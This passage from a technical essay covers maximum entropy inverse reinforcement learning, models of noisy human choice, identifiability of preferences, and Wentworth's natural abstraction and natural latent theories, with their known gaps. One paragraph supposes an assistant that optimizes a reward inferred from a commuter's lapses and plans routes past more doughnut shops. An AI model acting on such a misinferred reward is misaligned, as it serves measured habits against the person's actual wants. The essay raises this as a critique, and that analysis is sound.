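| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a clear margin. It works poorly when drivers are slightly inconsistent. The path model beats the action model by only 1.5 percentage points of distance, but its probabilities are much better. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 1.06 in log probability means that the path model typically gave the driver's real route almost three times as much probability.

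Better information about the trips helped at least as much as the better model. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report that a version that included data on time of day, accidents, construction and congestion matched 82.6% of the distance. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) extended IRL from one city to a worldwide road network and improved their measure of route quality by 16–24%.

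### When luck looks like choice

In the road network, each action has a predictable outcome, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Many other actions have uncertain outcomes, and the 2008 paper handled these with an approximation. It multiplied each path's exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along that path, then normalized over all paths.

Suppose a person can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 2 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble's average reward is 0. Under the approximation, the safe path has weight exp(1) = 2.72. The two gambling paths together have weight 0.5·exp(2) + 0.5·exp(−2) = 3.76, so the model gives the gamble a probability of 58%.

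This happens because the model gives the winning path 57% and the losing path 1%, as though a gambler won 98% of the time. No policy could produce the winning path more than half the time, even by always gambling. Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the agent choose the outcomes it would like at a "log cost". Rescaling the reward does not fix this. At any scale, the model gives the gamble at least about 47%, so it cannot represent someone who is moderately careful.

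Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing the entropy. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the person knows when taking it, and leaves out the uncertainty in what the world does next. Maximizing it under the same feature constraints gives a recursion, which one solves backwards from the last step:

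- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], the reward for action a in state s plus the expected value of the next state s′;
- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the available actions;
- π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), the probability of taking action a.

The recursion now accounts for chance by taking an ordinary average over outcomes. In the example, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble, so V is log(e + 1) = 1.313 and the probability of the gamble is exp(0 − 1.313), or 27%. If V were the largest Q instead of this softened maximum, the recursion would be the standard method for computing an optimal policy. With the softened maximum, it gives the same answer as the 2008 model when outcomes are certain.

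Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They made five flawed hovering flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the choices of an optimal controller. They then inferred a reward from these flights and built a new controller to be optimal for it. By the standard used for the original controller, the new one flew at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no reward made the flawed flights optimal. This result makes IRL attractive for more than imitation, because the learner recovered the purpose of the flights without copying their mistakes. However, the mistakes were random noise, which is the kind of error the method assumes.

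Later methods avoid solving the whole planning problem after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning (2016) estimates the expected features from sampled paths and trains a policy alongside the reward to supply useful samples. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the same year, trains a policy against a classifier that is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, but it yields no reusable reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) structures the classifier so that a reward can be recovered from it, though many of its guarantees, like the basis of guided cost learning, require each action to have only one possible outcome. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning works in the other direction, using the recursion to get from a known reward to a deliberately varied policy. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference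 derives it by treating success as an observed event and inferring which actions probably preceded it. Preference training of language models uses a related form. If developers maximize expected reward minus β times the relative entropy from a reference model, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β), which is the general maxent solution with the reference model as q. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models to reason, drops the relative entropy penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point.

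### People as noisy choosers

Reward models for language models usually assume that a person comparing two answers prefers the first with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the two-option case of the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people pick an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they make mistakes at random but make large mistakes less often than small ones. The model is easy to fit and never gives an observed choice zero probability, but it has several known faults as a description of how people choose.

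One problem is that the model counts near-duplicates as separate options. A commuter who likes the car and the bus equally takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, the model has three equally good options and predicts that the car's share will fall to one third, although the paint gives the commuter no reason to drive less. Maxent's general dependence on how options are described thus produces a false prediction. It also distorts inference. If a driver takes a highway half the time and otherwise uses ten nearly identical back-street routes equally often, a learner that counts eleven options concludes that the highway is worth log 10, or 2.3 units, more than any back street. The driver may instead have been choosing between "highway" and "back streets" with no preference for either.

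In the three-route example, if routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, 50/25/25 is the more sensible prediction, and equal thirds is an artefact of counting them as two separate routes.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem for robots that learn from human movements, where the possible paths form a continuum and almost every path has countless close neighbours. In its model, similar paths share their influence instead of each counting in full. The model explained people's choices better than the Boltzmann-rational model in a user study, and gave more accurate inferences in small simulated environments where the true reward was known. Somebody still has to decide which paths count as similar, so the choice of how to describe the options becomes a choice of how to measure the distance between them.

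Systematic error is a worse problem, because more data does not average it away. If a person intends to eat healthily but gives in nine times out of ten when passing a doughnut shop, the model infers that they value the doughnut log 9, or 2.2 units, more than walking on. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed that a learner can do better if its model of the person includes false beliefs and a bias towards the present, but this requires knowing which biases to include.

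Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine what they want. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward and planner could produce. The person may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do. They may always do what is worst by their own standards, and want the opposite. Or they may act without regard to any reward, in which case they could want anything. Further observation doesn't help, because these pairs produce the same behaviour in every possible situation.

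Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The pair we would call correct is probably more complicated, because it has to describe real human biases as well as real human wants. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from the behaviour itself.

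This problem is more basic than the ambiguity that Ziebart and colleagues removed. Maximum entropy IRL selects a reward because its formula fixes the planner in advance. With a different planner, the same taxi data yield different wants. Inference about other people is still possible, since people attribute wants to one another all the time and mostly agree. They do this using shared assumptions about when someone is confused, tempted or tired, and a learner needs some version of those assumptions too.

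*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how wrong the common models of the planner can be before the inferred reward misleads. If a person's best actions are always their most probable ones, the Boltzmann-rational model yields a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the person's errors follow a quite different pattern from the one it assumes. The doughnut eater fails this condition, as does anyone whose habitual choice is a mistake. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which the person values later rewards less, or to a wrong account of what actions lead to. A learner that underestimates someone's impatience will infer that they dislike whatever they put off. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors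 in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward.

### The observer's ignorance and the person's mistakes

A defender of maxent can object that most of this criticism applies to psychological theories, and Jaynes's rule is not one. When the model gives a route a 30% probability, that may describe only the observer's ignorance. Ziebart and colleagues note that uncertainty in behaviour can arise because the person acts on information the observer lacks, or because the person's choices are themselves random. The taxi results suggest that some of the apparent randomness came from missing information, since predictions improved once the model included traffic conditions that the drivers could see.

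Gleave and Toyer give the other reading, explaining that the entropy term lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which is a claim about the person. If the spread in the model instead reflects missing information, θ depends on which features the observer recorded, and adding a feature can change all the other weights. There is little reason to expect the same θ to hold in a new city unless the spread describes how the person chooses.

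Defenders of the method can cite two guarantees that don't depend on the demonstrator's psychology, so they hold even if the demonstrator is impulsive or confused. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extended the worst-case argument for log loss to sequences of decisions. Among all predictors that see events only as they unfold, the maximum causal entropy predictor has the smallest worst-case loss, provided the feature averages and the environment's probabilities are correct. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature averages gets as much reward as the demonstrator under any reward function that is linear in those features.

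This is a good reply for prediction and imitation when its conditions hold. One of those conditions has become harder to meet because modern systems often represent the reward with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

The reply is much weaker when someone optimizes the inferred reward in a new setting, which is what one would want from an AI system meant to serve people better than they can serve themselves. Matching a commuter's average number of doughnut stops gives a good forecast of the commute, and a system that copies the commute does no worse than the commuter. But an assistant that treats the inferred weight on doughnut stops as what the commuter wants, and can plan across the whole city, will find routes with more doughnut shops.

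## Wentworth's natural abstractions and Bayesian thinking on LessWrong

LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky took several central ideas from Jaynes and often credited him. The main one is that a probability describes what someone knows, rather than a property of the thing itself. Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of taking one's own imaginings for real properties of nature, or one's own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that someone knows is biased, without knowing which way. For that person, the probability of heads on the first flip is 1/2, although nothing physical about the coin corresponds to this number.

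Yudkowsky also followed Jaynes in treating probability theory as the standard for all reasoning. In another 2008 essay, he borrowed Jaynes's story of two medical researchers who each cure 70 of 100 patients. One planned to treat 100 patients, and the other planned to continue until the cure rate was clearly above 60%. Classical significance tests can treat the two results differently because the stopping rules differ. Jaynes and Yudkowsky held that the same data support the same conclusion. People can't do most of the calculations this standard calls for, but Yudkowsky argued that probability theory still explains why their shortcuts succeed or fail.

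None of this requires maxent, which is only one proposal for supplying the prior that a Bayesian needs. Suppose the biased coin favours one side by 2 to 1, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. A Bayesian who sees it land heads raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 5/9, because the coin now probably favours heads. If the only constraint is that each flip has a 1/2 chance of heads, maxent makes the flips independent, so the probability stays at 1/2.

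### Averages as evidence

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell recommend maxent to LessWrong readers as a generalization of Bayesian updating. In their example, adapted from Jaynes, the manager of a widget factory must guess how many red, yellow and green widgets customers will order today. The manager starts with a uniform prior. If the sales department reported at least 40 green orders, Bayes' rule would apply directly. In the example, however, the manager finds daily averages of 25 red, 50 yellow and 5 green in past records and adopts them as expected values. Wentworth and Lorell argue that Bayes' rule can't use this type of information, because an expected value is a fact about the manager's own distribution, not about the orders. They instead maximize entropy subject to the three expected values.

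For green widgets, maxent gives g orders a probability of about (1/6)(5/6)^g. The most probable number of green orders is therefore zero, at 17%, and there is a 13% chance of more than ten. A manager who thinks of orders as coming from many independent customers would use a Poisson distribution, which gives zero orders a probability of 0.7%. The daily records might show which distribution is better, since a run of days with four, five or six green orders would be strong evidence against the maxent answer, but the averages don't preserve the daily counts.

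One reader objected that an average of past orders is ordinary data, which the manager could condition on given a prior over whole sequences of days. The resulting estimate need not equal the average. For instance, after 15 heads in 20 flips, Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of 16/22, or 0.727, on the next flip, rather than the observed frequency of 0.75. An older example on LessWrong is a die that averages 3.5 over a billion throws. Maxent gives every face a probability of one sixth, while a prior with equal weight on all possible loadings gives 0.193 each for 3 and 4, and 0.141 each for 1 and 6.

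The objection holds for the factory, where the expected values come from records. The argument about types applies to the rarer case where someone learns an expected value without knowing what it is based on.

Wentworth and Lorell allow for prior knowledge by minimizing relative entropy from a starting distribution, but choosing that distribution requires the same kind of judgment as choosing a Bayesian prior.

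### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's research uses maxent differently, to describe the detail that a good summary leaves out. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a few numbers such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict its effects at a distance, because collisions scramble everything else. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* generalize from cases like this. An abstraction summarizes whatever information about one part of the world matters far away, and in practice the summary is usually small.

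The natural abstraction hypothesis adds a claim about minds. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts: many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions, and the abstractions consist mostly of information that is relevant at a distance.

If this is right, it would help with AI alignment. Researchers could expect to find familiar concepts inside a neural network if they knew how to look, and they would have a better chance of specifying what people want, because people care about things like trees and windows rather than quantum fields. Wentworth's evidence includes the speed at which babies learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so eliminating the wrong ones would take about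 2^1,000,000 examples. A baby needs only one or two, so it must already have a short list of things a word might mean.

### The 2022 conjecture

A summary is more useful if the remaining detail has a simple form. Wentworth (2022), in *Maxent and Abstractions*, conjectured that it usually does. Given the high-level summary, the low-level state x should follow a maxent distribution,

P(x | summary) = q(x) exp(λ·Σ fᵢ(x))/Z,

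where each feature fᵢ depends only on a small neighbourhood and the multipliers λ carry the same information as the summary. In a gas, fᵢ is the energy of one molecule and λ is fixed by the temperature. Wentworth offered two partial arguments for extending this pattern beyond physics.

The first builds on Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which a whispered message passes down a line. The theorem concerns a series of nested boundaries around part of the world, where anything inside can affect the outside only through each boundary in turn. The information a boundary carries about the original state can't increase from one boundary to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, after which each boundary passes on almost all the information it receives. Wentworth proves that information can pass without loss only through a deterministic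 constraint, a quantity that has the same value at both boundaries. For a sealed box of gas, the boundaries can be successive moments in time. Information about the energy, volume and number of molecules survives, and the rest is eventually lost.

The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a random error of about 1 mm each time, then cuts two copies of each of those, and so on. After 20 rounds, a single string is typically off by 4.5 mm, but the average of the million or so strings is off by only about 1 mm. No length passes exactly from one round to the next, but the average changes less and less, so it still carries information about the original after any number of rounds.

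The link to maxent comes from what an observer at each boundary should believe about the original state. An observer one boundary further out should hold a weighted average of the distributions that observers at the previous boundary might hold. This averaging tends to raise entropy, and because it is linear, the quantities it can preserve are expected values. If entropy rises as far as these expected values allow, the distribution approaches the maxent one. This would answer a question Wentworth raised on AXRP about why so many useful distributions maximize entropy under expected-value constraints rather than other kinds of constraint.

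Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy, though it held up in numerical checks on small systems. It treats distance as a single line of boundaries, so it cannot show that the features are sums of local terms. Its conclusion also has little content unless there are few conserved expected values. For example, any distribution over the six faces of a die is the maxent distribution under some set of five expected values, because five are enough to determine it.

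Wentworth's second argument addresses both points. He starts with the state of a large system and repeatedly redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. Redrawing a variable erases any detail recorded only there, but information recorded in many places survives. Wentworth identifies the natural abstractions with the surviving information, then applies a theorem about when data have a short summary.

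The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns repeated independent measurements of the same thing. If a fixed number of statistics captures all that the measurements reveal about an unknown θ, however many measurements there are, their distribution must belong to an exponential family. Normally distributed measurements, for example, need only a mean and a variance. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extended the result to variables that interact, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. The proof has three main steps:

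1. Compare the probability of the data under θ with their probability under a reference value θ₀. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of terms, each involving only a few neighbouring variables.
2. Suppose D numbers summarize everything in the data that bears on θ. The whole sum can then depend on the data only through those D numbers.
3. A sum of many separate local terms can meet this condition only if nearly all of them contribute through at most D shared totals. Undoing the logarithm gives the exponential form.

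Some variables may not fit the pattern. If each variable has at most k others in its immediate neighbourhood and the summary consists of D numbers, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. With k = 6 and D = 10, that means fewer than 360, which is negligible in a system of a million variables. The theorem also needs some smoothness condition on the summary because, as one reader noted, a sufficiently irregular function can encode any list of numbers in a single number, which would make the summary's dimension meaningless.

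To apply the theorem, Wentworth treated the initial state as θ and the state after long resampling as the data. If only a small set of quantities survived, the distribution would have to take the maxent form, with features that are sums of local terms. Besides the exceptions, *Maxent and Abstractions* names another gap. The quantities that survive resampling match those in the Telephone argument in the limit, but they may not match when conservation is only approximate.

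A more serious problem is that the argument requires the resampled state to keep the original system's sparse pattern of interactions, and Wentworth's proof of this later turned out to be wrong. Wentworth then gave an 80% chance that the statement itself is false. The generalized theorem still holds under its own assumptions, but its link to natural abstractions is missing.

### What the theorems leave open

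Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) also question the Telephone Theorem in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. They restate it as the claim that an observer's beliefs about the original state eventually stop changing from one boundary to the next. They point out that the theorem does not limit a summary's size, since it holds even in a system that preserves every detail forever. Wentworth had cited it as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. The maxent argument depends on summaries being small, which therefore has to be established by observation.

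They also doubt that the infinite limit is the right thing to study. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory that keeps only what survives at unlimited distance would discard it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, came to a similar conclusion about a related theorem. He shares the hope that concepts such as "window" resemble energy in a gas. But he found that the theorem required infinitely many variables, whereas there are only finitely many windows, and that its limit did not match the behaviour of large finite systems.

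Wentworth largely agreed, replying that the proofs were sketches, written at the level of precision that seemed likely to carry over to the finite case, and that this case had proved harder than expected. Experiments had not filled the gap either. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, though one on an image-generating network went quite well.

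Wentworth conceded less on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each position gives information about the other, so the pair contains redundant information. If a physicist instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which favours variables that each describe one small region. This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes some descriptions that work well, such as the centres of mass that physicists use.

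### Natural latents

By May 2023 Wentworth was looking for a better foundation than the Telephone Theorem, and proposed one in *The Lightcone Theorem*. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) now gives the most developed version of the theory, which no longer uses infinite distance. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

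A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two well-separated regions give almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in the other.

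Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. A redundant latent is something they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Alice has her guarantee only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it, because Bob could use either one as his latent.

The theorem also addresses the complaint about finite systems, because small violations of its conditions cause only small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and records which side came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always agree. If she knows the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12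 bits.

The guarantee has limits. Many systems have no natural latent, and the agents must already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so the choice of variables still matters. Even if a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, it may be too hard to compute, much as a coded message contains all the information in the original but can't be read without the key. The theorem also doesn't prove that minds will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell expect that they will, because such a latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the two parts share. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the broader hypothesis of convergence. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers are working on these questions.

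The new proofs use entropy to measure errors but do not maximize it, and the detail beneath a natural latent can follow any distribution. For example, two laboratories might each take thousands of measurements of the same quantity, with errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Cauchy distributions with an unknown centre do not form an exponential family, and no short summary of the measurements captures all their information about the centre. Yet both laboratories will estimate nearly the same centre, and their measurements are independent given its true value, so the centre is approximately a natural latent. Where the maxent form holds, as in a gas, it still makes the low-level detail much easier to compute with, which was the main practical gain Wentworth hoped for in 2022.
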